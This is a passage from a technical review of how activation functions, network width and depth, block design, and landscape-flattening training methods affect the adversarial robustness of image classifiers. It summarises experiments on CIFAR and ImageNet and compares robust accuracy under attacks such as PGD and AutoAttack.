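| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use ordinary ReLU at test time, so they are not smooth. Using parametric softplus throughout training and at test time gave 38.7%. So about two thirds of the 5.7-point gain came from better training, and at most a third came from the network being smoother under attack.

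A test with ELU, which follows an exponential curve below zero, also suggests that the kink reduces robustness. One parameter sets ELU's slope just below zero, while the slope just above zero is always 1. Robust accuracy was 41.1% when the two slopes matched and 33.2% when the slope below zero was 2. A version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost only 0.5 percentage points over the same range.

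There is much less evidence on geometry. Xie and colleagues plotted the input landscape around a randomly selected image and found it much smoother with SiLU than with ReLU. They say other images gave similar plots, but they report no measurements of slope or curvature.

The advantage of smooth activations was less consistent on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18 tested with AutoAttack, softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. SiLU's training error was also 4.1 points higher, so the network was underfitting. By contrast, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU was the best activation on CIFAR-10, although smooth activations in general were not reliably more robust and ReLU remained a good choice.

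### How sharply the activation bends

Smooth activations differ in how tightly they curve around zero. Yu, Su and Zhu isolate this property in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They use three variants of a rounded ReLU, in which a larger $\alpha$ gives a tighter bend. Differentiating one variant and multiplying by $x$ produces the next. With $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha x})$, they are:

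| Variant | Formula | Peak second derivative | $\alpha$ for a peak of 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 + e^{\alpha x})$ | $\alpha/4$ | 16 to 40 |
| Second | $x\,s$ | $\alpha/2$ | 8 to 20 |
| Third | $x\,s + \alpha x^2 s(1-s)$ | $\alpha$ | 4 to 10 |

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each whole-number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50, using the adversarial training method DAJAT and a budget of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The three variants' curves differed when plotted against $\alpha$ but nearly coincided when plotted against the peak second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the peak reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined.

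WideResNet-28-10 showed the same rise and fall when trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. ResNet-18 also showed it with two other training methods and on CIFAR-100. The next table compares the tuned activations with common ones on ResNet-18.

| Activation | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
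|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| First variant | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Second variant | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third variant | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Ordinary SiLU is the second variant with $\alpha = 1$. Its peak is 0.5, and the best range starts at eight times that. All three variants approach ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. The best activation in the table, the second variant with $\alpha = 14$, is in effect a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner. It never differs from ReLU by more than 0.02, whereas SiLU differs by up to 0.28.

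The peak second derivative cannot be the only property that matters, because ELU and GELU have similar peaks but differ by more than eight points. ELU levels off at $-1$ for very negative inputs, while GELU returns to zero. The three variants within the family all have the general shape of ReLU, which may be why the peak second derivative alone describes them so well.

Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once. The results at neighbouring values of $\alpha$ partly make up for this, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the exact limits of 4 and 10. The 3.1-point lead over GELU also comes from comparing a tuned activation with an untuned one. Both architectures were residual CNNs, so the best range could differ for a vision transformer.

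### Does a flatter weight landscape explain the range?

Yu, Su and Zhu propose that bending too sharply hurts robustness by sharpening the weight landscape. They analyse a fully connected network with a single output $f$, a target $y$ and the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Take a weight or bias $\theta_k$ that feeds neuron $i$, whose input is $z_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $z_i$, and $c_k$ the signal that the weight multiplies, or 1 for a bias. Then

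$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k^2} = (\delta_i c_k)^2 + (f-y)\,c_k^2\,D_i, \qquad D_i = \frac{\sigma''(z_i)}{\sigma'(z_i)}\,\delta_i + \sigma'(z_i)^2 \sum_t W_{ti}^2 D_t.$$

The sum runs over the neurons $t$ of the next layer, $W_{ti}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $t$, and $D$ is zero at the output. The activation's second derivative therefore appears at the neuron itself and again at every later layer, multiplied by the error $f - y$. The formula is exact for one or two hidden layers, but in deeper networks it omits interactions between neurons in the same layer.

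According to the formula, a larger $\sigma''$ does not necessarily make the landscape sharper, because the error and the other factors can have either sign. On ResNet-18, the measured root mean square of these second derivatives was lowest when the activation's peak was between 4 and 10, the same range that gave the best robust accuracy.

However, they took this measurement on networks with standard training. Such networks usually fit nearly all their training images, so the error $f - y$ should be close to zero, and so should the term containing $\sigma''$. Yu, Su and Zhu argue that the error stays large in adversarial training. This is plausible, but it means the measurement should be taken on adversarially trained networks.

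There is a more basic difficulty, which is that changing $\alpha$ does not change what these networks can compute. Each variant satisfies

$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sigma_1(\alpha x).$$

ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 both use batch normalisation, which rescales each signal, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Multiplying every gain and shift by 14, and shrinking later weights where necessary, makes a network with ordinary SiLU compute exactly the same function as one with $\alpha = 14$. The two designs can therefore have the same input landscapes and robust accuracy. But the second derivative of the loss with respect to a gain is 196 times smaller in the SiLU network, so the raw weight Hessian does not fairly compare settings of $\alpha$.

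$\alpha$ does change where training starts and how weight decay affects the result. Yu, Su and Zhu attribute the low robustness below a peak of 4 to limited expressive power. Given the identity above, the limit must be in what training finds from the usual starting point. The best range presumably also depends on the size of the signals that reach the activation.

Results on weight decay fit this explanation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that smooth activations worked well only when the gains and shifts of batch normalisation were exempt from weight decay. Shrinking the gains pushes the inputs of a smooth activation towards zero, where the function is almost linear, while ReLU keeps its shape at any scale. Even with weight decay tuned for each activation, ReLU did better in most of their settings under a basic 100-epoch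 recipe. SiLU overtook it only under a 400-epoch recipe that also averaged the weights over training.

### Activation curvature and the input landscape

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla and colleagues ran a smaller test of the second variant, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD with five restarts. The table gives robust accuracy at the end of training.

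| $\alpha$ | Peak second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% |

Test robustness rose up to a peak of 5 and was lower for ReLU, which agrees with the later, larger sweep. Activations with low curvature shrank the gap between training and test images, but mostly by fitting the training images less well.

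Singla and colleagues also measured the input landscape, which few of these experiments do. Among four smooth activations, those with more curvature gave the input Hessian a higher largest eigenvalue. But the accuracies they report give little support to their argument that activations with more curvature lower robustness, at least when training stops at the best point. LiSHT, which has the most curvature, then had a robust accuracy of 50.3%, followed by GELU at 50.2%, Mish at 49.6% and SiLU at 49.4%. Robustness rose slightly with curvature in the input landscape, although the differences are small enough to be noise. When training ran to the end, LiSHT fell to 47.2%, below the other three.

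On CIFAR-100, the network was more robust with SiLU than with ReLU at the end of training (24.3% versus 18.8%), but with early stopping both reached about 26%. The activation strongly affected how much robustness the network lost during training, but had very little effect on the best robustness it reached.

### Width and depth

Adding filters to each layer usually raises clean accuracy, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that it can make a network's predictions less stable. Besides clean accuracy, they measured *perturbation stability*, the share of images on which no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction, right or wrong. A network that always predicts "cat" has perfect stability but is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity.

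The training objective also has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right].$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the rise in the loss within the budget. Standard adversarial training has $\lambda = 1$. TRADES measures the change in the outputs instead of the loss.

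Wu, Chen and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10, using TRADES with $\lambda = 6$. As width increased, clean accuracy rose and perturbation stability fell steadily. A network five times as wide as the basic version had slightly higher robust accuracy than one ten times as wide. The TRADES penalty term was larger in the ten-times-wide network than in the basic one. Widening the network therefore changed the input landscape, since this term measures how far the outputs move within the perturbation budget.

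They explain the result through the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can raise the loss. Their theory predicts that this slope is steeper in wider networks at a fixed $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues' bound suggests the opposite for very wide networks, but it averages over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one.

Wu, Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ for wider networks, which complicates comparisons that keep the training recipe fixed. If researchers choose $\lambda$ on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, the recipe suits the narrow network better, and part of the measured effect of width is due to $\lambda$.

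The effect of width also depends on where it is in the network. WideResNets process the image in three stages, each on a coarser grid than the one before. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that narrowing either of the first two stages of WideResNet-34-10 lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, while narrowing the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage further, from four times the basic width to two, lowered robust accuracy. Reducing depth showed a similar pattern.

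Huang and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They adversarially trained 343 networks with different depths in the three stages and 512 with different widths. Neither total depth nor total width correlated strongly with robust accuracy, which varied a lot among networks that used similar amounts of computation. The most robust networks for a given amount of computation had fewer blocks and fewer filters in the last stage.

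They then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. Let $D$ be the total number of blocks over the three stages and $W$ the sum of the three widening factors. Robust accuracy rose until $D/(D+W)$ reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. Common designs are well below this ratio. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and three widening factors of 10, which gives 0.29, and WideResNet-70-16 gives 0.41. One network they designed using this ratio has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15. It was more robust than WideResNet-70-16 with a fourteenth of the parameters.

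The benefit of a larger network also depends on its activation function. In the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 raised robust accuracy by 6.4 points with ReLU but only 3.7 with SiLU. The ReLU version of ResNet-152 reached 39.4%, still below the SiLU version of the much smaller ResNet-50. Singla and colleagues found that a WideResNet-28 with SiLU and a widening factor of 4 matched one with ReLU and a factor of 15, although SiLU's advantage disappeared in very wide networks.

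### Inside the residual block

The standard block in a WideResNet has two 3-by-3 convolutions and a shortcut around them. Huang and colleagues changed this block step by step in a large network, adjusting its width to keep the amount of computation nearly constant. They first replaced it with a *bottleneck* block, which reduces the number of channels before its 3-by-3 convolution and restores it afterwards. They then split that convolution into parallel groups, and later into a hierarchy of smaller convolutions. Finally, they added squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel by a factor computed from the whole image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after TRADES training. CW is a 40-step gradient attack that uses a different loss from PGD.

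| Block | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| With parallel groups | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| With hierarchy | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |

The total gain is more than three points, and results varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between repeated runs. Two design details mattered more than standard training would suggest. Placing the activation before each convolution instead of after it substantially improved the basic block. Squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness in its usual form and helped only after Huang and colleagues added a second shortcut around it. They suspect that without this shortcut it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much.

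RobustResNet-A1 combines the new block with the scaling rule. It has about half the parameters of WideResNet-28-10 and uses a similar amount of computation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.4%, compared with 51.7% for the WideResNet. Measured by accuracy under CW, the size of the advantage depended heavily on the training loss. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

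| Training | WideResNet-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.97% | 56.06% | 5.1 |
| TRADES | 53.15% | 55.72% | 2.6 |
| MART | 52.88% | 54.42% | 1.5 |

The same design change improved robustness more than three times as much under one loss as under another. With 500,000 extra training images and the longer recipe, RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point above the 62.8% that another group had obtained with WideResNet-28-10. The designs ranked in the same order in every case, but all of these results depend on the training as well as the architecture.

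Huang and colleagues ranked the blocks by accuracy under attack, without comparing the slopes or curvatures of their loss landscapes. The higher-ranked blocks could have gentler landscapes, or they could fit the perturbed training images better. They are also more accurate on clean images, so better fitting explains at least part of their robustness.

### Paths through a vision transformer

Vision transformers have shortcut connections like those of a ResNet. If a layer turns $x$ into $x + A(x)$, where $A$ is the attention operation, its Jacobian is $I + J_A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_A$ is the Jacobian of $A$. A gradient flowing back from the loss to the pixels can therefore pass through the layer's attention or skip it along the shortcut (also called the residual path). An attacker normally uses the sum of the gradients from all such routes.

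*Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, a CVPR 2026 paper, separates these routes with gradient path masking and identifies the residual path as a major source of useful information for an attacker. Removing the path may not help, however. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that residual connections make CNNs more robust, and the path gives adversarial training gradients as clear as those it gives an attacker.

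The same paper finds that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations between distant patches than between neighbouring ones. Hybrid designs add convolutions to make a transformer treat neighbouring patches together, so they may work against this reliance on distant patches. The paper proposes a two-stage training scheme as a remedy, which improved robustness across several ViT variants. Because the remedy changes the training, it is harder to attribute a hybrid's weakness to its design.

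### Searching for robust designs without adversarial training

All the component experiments above used adversarial training, which could hide differences between the designs. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) therefore searched for CNNs that resist attack after standard training. The search changes many components at once, so it tests whether architecture alone can provide robustness, but not which component provides it.

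Their search started from NSGA-Net, a CNN from an earlier evolutionary search. It created four mutated copies in each of 100 generations, trained them on clean CIFAR-10 images for at most 30 minutes and kept the best network. The score combined clean accuracy $C$ with accuracy under attack $A$, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16A}.$$

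The score is a weighted harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy given 16 times the weight. The attack was FGSM, because stronger attacks would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, leaving the search no way to compare their robustness. The best network scored 0.80, with 87% clean accuracy and 33% accuracy under FGSM.

Valentim and colleagues then trained this network and NSGA-Net ten times each, for longer, with and without adversarial perturbations. As in the search, they measured accuracy under attack only on images that the network classified correctly when clean. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

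| | NSGA-Net, standard | NERO-Net, standard | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 47.13% | 40.40% |

With standard training, NERO-Net resists FGSM on almost half of these images but PGD on almost none. Damaging perturbations therefore exist within the budget, but FGSM's single full-length step misses many of them. The search seems to have found a network whose gradient at the clean image poorly predicts how the loss changes over that distance.

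After adversarial training, NERO-Net was less robust than NSGA-Net, the network from which the search began. Its accuracy on all test images under AutoAttack was 34%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues point out that NERO-Net has eight times as many parameters and may need a different training recipe. The experiments on width make this explanation credible.

NERO-Net did better against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5, which neither the search nor the adversarial training had used. After adversarial training, it withstood the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack on 71% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 61% for NSGA-Net. After standard training, it withstood 20-step PGD on 8.7%, compared with 0.3% for NSGA-Net. The search may have found some real $\ell_2$ robustness by accident, but Valentim and colleagues did not run AutoAttack's gradient-free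 attack in this test. They also report no measurements of the landscape that would explain the difference.

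## Experiments that flatten the landscape during training

If the geometry of the loss governs robustness, flattening the loss during training should make a network harder to attack. Such experiments test cause and effect better than measurements on finished networks, because the researchers change the geometry deliberately. A gain in measured robustness still has three possible explanations. The flatter landscape may have caused it. Something else, such as training on attacked images, may have caused both the gain and the flatness. Or the network may be no more robust than before, and training only made its gradients less useful to the attack, which is called gradient masking. Training on clean images alone rules out attacked images as the cause, and testing with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, makes it harder to mistake gradient masking for robustness.

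### Penalties on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, added a penalty on how much the input gradient changes over a short step:

$$\left\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $z$ is a unit vector in the direction of the FGSM step, and $h$ is the length of the step. Because the two gradients come from different points, the penalty also reflects the kinks of a ReLU network, which a Hessian at a single point misses. The penalty is zero for a loss with no curvature, even if the loss is steep. In the earlier example of a loss with slope 0.5 and curvature 40, a step of 0.1 raises the slope to 4.5, so the penalty is $(4.5 - 0.5)^2 = 16$.

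Qin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched the whole budget for the point where the loss departs furthest from a straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\right|.$$

They penalised both $\gamma$ and the size of the straight-line change, $|\delta^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)|$, at that point. No perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than its straight-line change plus $\gamma$. In the same example, with a budget of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the straight-line rise is 0.05, so the loss rises by 0.25 in total.

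According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, both methods train quickly but only match the robustness of adversarial training. The curvature penalty is still useful for testing whether flatness itself causes robustness, because the network never has to classify an attacked image. Qin and colleagues' method separates flatness from exposure to attacks less cleanly, because its search for the worst point is itself a kind of attack.

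You and Lee lowered curvature by changing the loss in adversarial training. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its Hessian with respect to them has no eigenvalue above one half. If a perturbation changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the attacked loss is therefore at most

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \Delta z^\top (p - y) + \tfrac14 \|\Delta z\|^2.$$

Training on this bound penalises every change in the logits, even those that do not raise the loss. You and Lee added the bound to existing methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, generally fell. The table shows robust accuracy without the bound and with it applied throughout training. Methods whose names begin with FGSM build their training perturbations in a single step.

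| Method | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 37.42% → 42.54% | 37.22% → 41.53% |
| Adversarial training (10-step PGD) | 51.82% → 53.39% | 48.33% → 49.91% |
| FGSM-UAP | 51.83% → 52.77% | 47.75% → 47.76% |
| FGSM-PGI | 51.75% → 52.43% | 48.41% → 48.35% |
| FGSM-RS | 44.66% → 41.54% | 43.34% → 38.48% |

With the bound, FGSM-UAP and FGSM-PGI gained nearly a point under PGD but nothing under AutoAttack, so the bound seems to have weakened PGD without making the networks more robust. 10-step adversarial training kept a gain of 1.6 points under AutoAttack. FGSM-RS lost almost five points, which You and Lee attribute to its poor training perturbations. The bound also limits the logits directly, so lower curvature may be a by-product of whatever improved robustness.

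### A penalty on the slope

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the slope of the loss, and only on clean images:

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L}(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_1.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is 4/255, and preprocessing divides the pixel values by $\sigma = 0.225$. The second term is 1.2 times the rise in loss that an FGSM step would cause if the loss were linear. Adjusting the weights to reduce a gradient requires a second round of backpropagation, so a training step takes five passes through the network, compared with two for standard training and eight for adversarial training with 3-step PGD. In practice, each batch took 63% as long with the penalty as with adversarial training.

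They trained Swin-B on ImageNet with this penalty and with adversarial training, starting from a pretrained network both times.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the full budget, the penalty gave the network 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, without training it on attacked images. Weakened gradients are unlikely to explain the gain, since it holds under AutoAttack and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell smoothly towards zero as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255. This is good evidence that lowering the slope can cause robustness.

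The slope at the clean image does not fully explain robustness, though. The gap to adversarial training widens from 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty controls the slope near the image but not the curvature further out. Some of the widening may instead come from the budget used in adversarial training, which was 4/255. Training with a smaller budget might have given better results at 1/255.

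Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and training for 30 more epochs increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. This network had a slightly lower average slope than the adversarially trained one, but its robust accuracy was still 3.6 points lower. Part of the reason may be that the penalised network often had gentle slopes around misclassified images too, where flattening the loss cannot raise robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network's slopes were mostly steep around the images it misclassified.

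Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also raised robustness without penalising the size of the gradient. They trained Swin-B so that the gradient of a class's logit would follow the edges in the image, as it does in robust networks. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.0%, with 76.8% clean accuracy. They conclude that the pattern of the gradient itself contributes to robustness. But the objective may also have lowered the slope. Similar objectives based on the loss gradient or on saliency maps did not work well.

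### Why kinks hinder the penalty

Earlier researchers had tried similar penalties and found them much weaker than adversarial training. To test whether ReLU was responsible, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU. They fine-tuned the original and both modified networks for three epochs to repair the damage from the swap, then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training.

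| Activation | Slope penalty, clean | Slope penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty but only one point under adversarial training. With GELU, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, the same share as in Swin-B. The activation therefore seems to matter much more for the penalty than the choice between convolution and attention, although the evidence comes from only one CNN and one transformer.

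A single hidden unit shows the difficulty. Suppose its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$ and the input $x$ is 1. The slope with respect to $x$ is 1 if $b$ is above $-1$ and 0 if it is below. The derivative of this slope with respect to $b$ is zero on both sides, so gradient descent on the penalty never moves $b$. If the rest of the loss pushes $b$ from $-1.05$ to $-0.95$, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, even though its derivative is zero at both values. With SiLU, the same change in $b$ raises the slope from 0.475 to 0.525, which matches the change predicted by multiplying the slope's derivative, about 0.5, by the 0.1 change in $b$.

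In a full ReLU network, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by shrinking weights or increasing confidence, but the gradient contains no information about which units to switch on or off. This may be why clean accuracy fell to 17%. The result shows that this penalty is a poor way to make a ReLU network's slopes gentle, but not that gentle slopes fail to protect such networks, since adversarial training makes their slopes gentle and does protect them.

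Even with smooth activations, training could collapse unless it used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to the optimiser rather than to ReLU.

### Perturbing the weights

Flattening the weight landscape is a less direct test, because a flat weight landscape guarantees robustness only in a very small region around an image. Researchers flatten it mainly to narrow the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. In the 200-epoch run by Wu and colleagues, test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The weight landscape, measured on attacked images, was flat until then and sharpened afterwards as the gap grew. They saw the same trend in VGG-19 and WideResNet-34-10.

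To flatten the landscape deliberately, they proposed *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), which attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta + v).$$

Each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all the images in a batch share one weight perturbation $v$. Its limit in layer $l$ is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers makes no difference. With the default settings, a training step works as follows:

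1. Run PGD on each image using the current weights.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images most.
3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights, return to the original weights and apply the gradient there.

Wu and colleagues report that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattened the weight landscape and consistently improved the robustness of several adversarial training methods. All the networks they compared were trained on attacked images, so exposure to attacks cannot explain the gain. But AWP is also a strong regulariser, and the experiments do not show whether flatness itself narrowed the gap between training and test robustness or only accompanied reduced overfitting. Flatness alone does not ensure the highest test robustness, since early stopping gave the flattest landscape among the existing methods they compared but not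 the most robust network.

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced to improve accuracy on new data, uses nearly the same procedure. It moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction of steepest ascent, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. To first order, the loss at the moved weights is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|_2,$$

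so SAM penalises the slope in weight space much as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalise the slope in input space. On attacked images, SAM differs from one-step AWP mainly in using a single distance for all the weights instead of a relative limit for each layer.

SAM's effect on ordinary training depends strongly on the architecture. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, SAM raised clean ImageNet accuracy by 16.6% in relative terms for MLP-Mixer and 7.1% for ViT, but only 1.0% for ResNet-152. Without SAM, ViT and MLP-Mixer had ended in sharper regions than ResNet, so SAM helped more where there was more sharpness to remove. The gains were larger on corrupted photographs and on drawings and other renditions. These images were not adversarial, however, so the gains are only weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

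### Fine-tuning only the sharpest layers

In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested SAM in adversarial training, first on whole vision transformers and then on a few layers at a time. Their method begins with ordinary adversarial training. It then ranks the layers by the size of the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to each layer's weights, selects about 5% of them (two of 36 in the smaller networks), and fine-tunes only these with SAM. It repeats the ranking every ten epochs.

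The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. SGD is ordinary gradient descent applied to the whole network. DeiT is a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe.

| Network | PGD: SGD | PGD: SAM | PGD: SAFER | AutoAttack: SGD | AutoAttack: SAM | AutoAttack: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10% | 54.45% | 68.50% | 43.62% | 45.12% | 50.12% |
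| DeiT-S | 51.88% | 53.64% | 70.26% | 47.10% | 46.55% | 51.58% |
| ViT-S | 50.86% | 52.10% | 68.89% | 46.37% | 48.11% | 50.12% |
| ViT-B | 52.98% | 53.63% | 71.95% | 49.06% | 51.84% | 53.51% |
| Swin-S | 48.53% | 51.60% | 52.00% | 44.88% | 47.25% | 50.10% |

Applying SAM to the whole network changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between $-0.6$ and $+2.8$ points. SAFER gained a substantial 4 to 7 points over SGD under AutoAttack, but its gains under PGD were 18 to 20 points for the DeiT and ViT networks. Most of the gain under PGD was therefore due to a less effective attack. In these networks, AutoAttack finds a damaging perturbation for about a quarter of the images on which PGD fails. For Swin-S, the gap between the attacks is only two points.

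Gopal and colleagues offer two arguments against gradient masking. According to the supplement to *SAFER*, PGD with 100 steps does no more damage to DeiT-Ti than PGD with 20, but uninformative gradients would also keep the extra steps from doing more damage. Gopal and colleagues also point out that perturbations made on other networks do less damage than direct attacks, which rules out only masking so severe that the transferred perturbations would do more. The drop from 68.5% to 50.1% under AutoAttack is more informative than either check.

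Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. After training with SAM, ConViT-S, a transformer that initially attends mostly to nearby patches, had 38.7% accuracy under PGD but 45.0% under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack. The two tests may have used different settings.

The most useful control was to fine-tune randomly chosen layers instead of the sharpest ones. On DeiT-Ti, this reproduced 17 of the 20 points gained under PGD but fewer than two of the 6.5 gained under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning any few layers at a time seems to make PGD less effective, but most of the real gain in robustness seems to come from choosing the sharpest layers. ViT-S and Swin-B also did better under AutoAttack with the sharpest layers than with random ones, by 3.9 and 7.6 points.

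This still does not show that flatness caused the improvement. The ranking selects the layers with the largest gradients, where a small update lowers the attacked loss fastest, so they might be the best layers to fine-tune with any optimiser. Gopal and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the same layers without SAM, a comparison that would distinguish the two explanations. They rely on plots of the selected layers as evidence that SAFER flattens the landscape.

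In their results, transformers also seem to benefit more than CNNs. Compared with SGD, SAFER raised accuracy under PGD by 3.4 points for ResNet-18, 1.6 for WideResNet-34-10 and 20.4 for DeiT-Ti. They do not report accuracy under AutoAttack for the CNNs, so much of the difference could be due to PGD being a weak attack on DeiT-Ti. For a given transformer, nearly the same five layers were the sharpest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but their positions differed between transformers, which is a clearer sign that the architecture matters.

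### Uneven curvature in CLIP

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, adapted the size of the weight perturbation to each layer. They used CLIP, a network that is trained on pairs of images and captions and classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. For three versions of its vision transformer, they estimated the trace of each layer's weight Hessian and divided it by the number of weights. The supplement reports differences of more than tenfold between layers.

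Part of the variation may come from differences in weight size, since shrinking one layer's weights by a factor of 3.2 and compensating elsewhere raises that layer's curvature tenfold. For the same reason, the result supports scaling weight perturbations to each layer, as AWP already does, at least as much as it supports a curvature-based method.

Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, freezes CLIP's weights and uses LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each layer in the form of a product of two narrow matrices. GRACE also attacks each layer with a weight perturbation of the same form. The perturbation's rank, the number of independent directions it can use, is highest in the sharpest fifth of the layers and lowest in the flattest fifth. Another loss term encourages similar features for clean images, attacked images, and clean images under perturbed weights.

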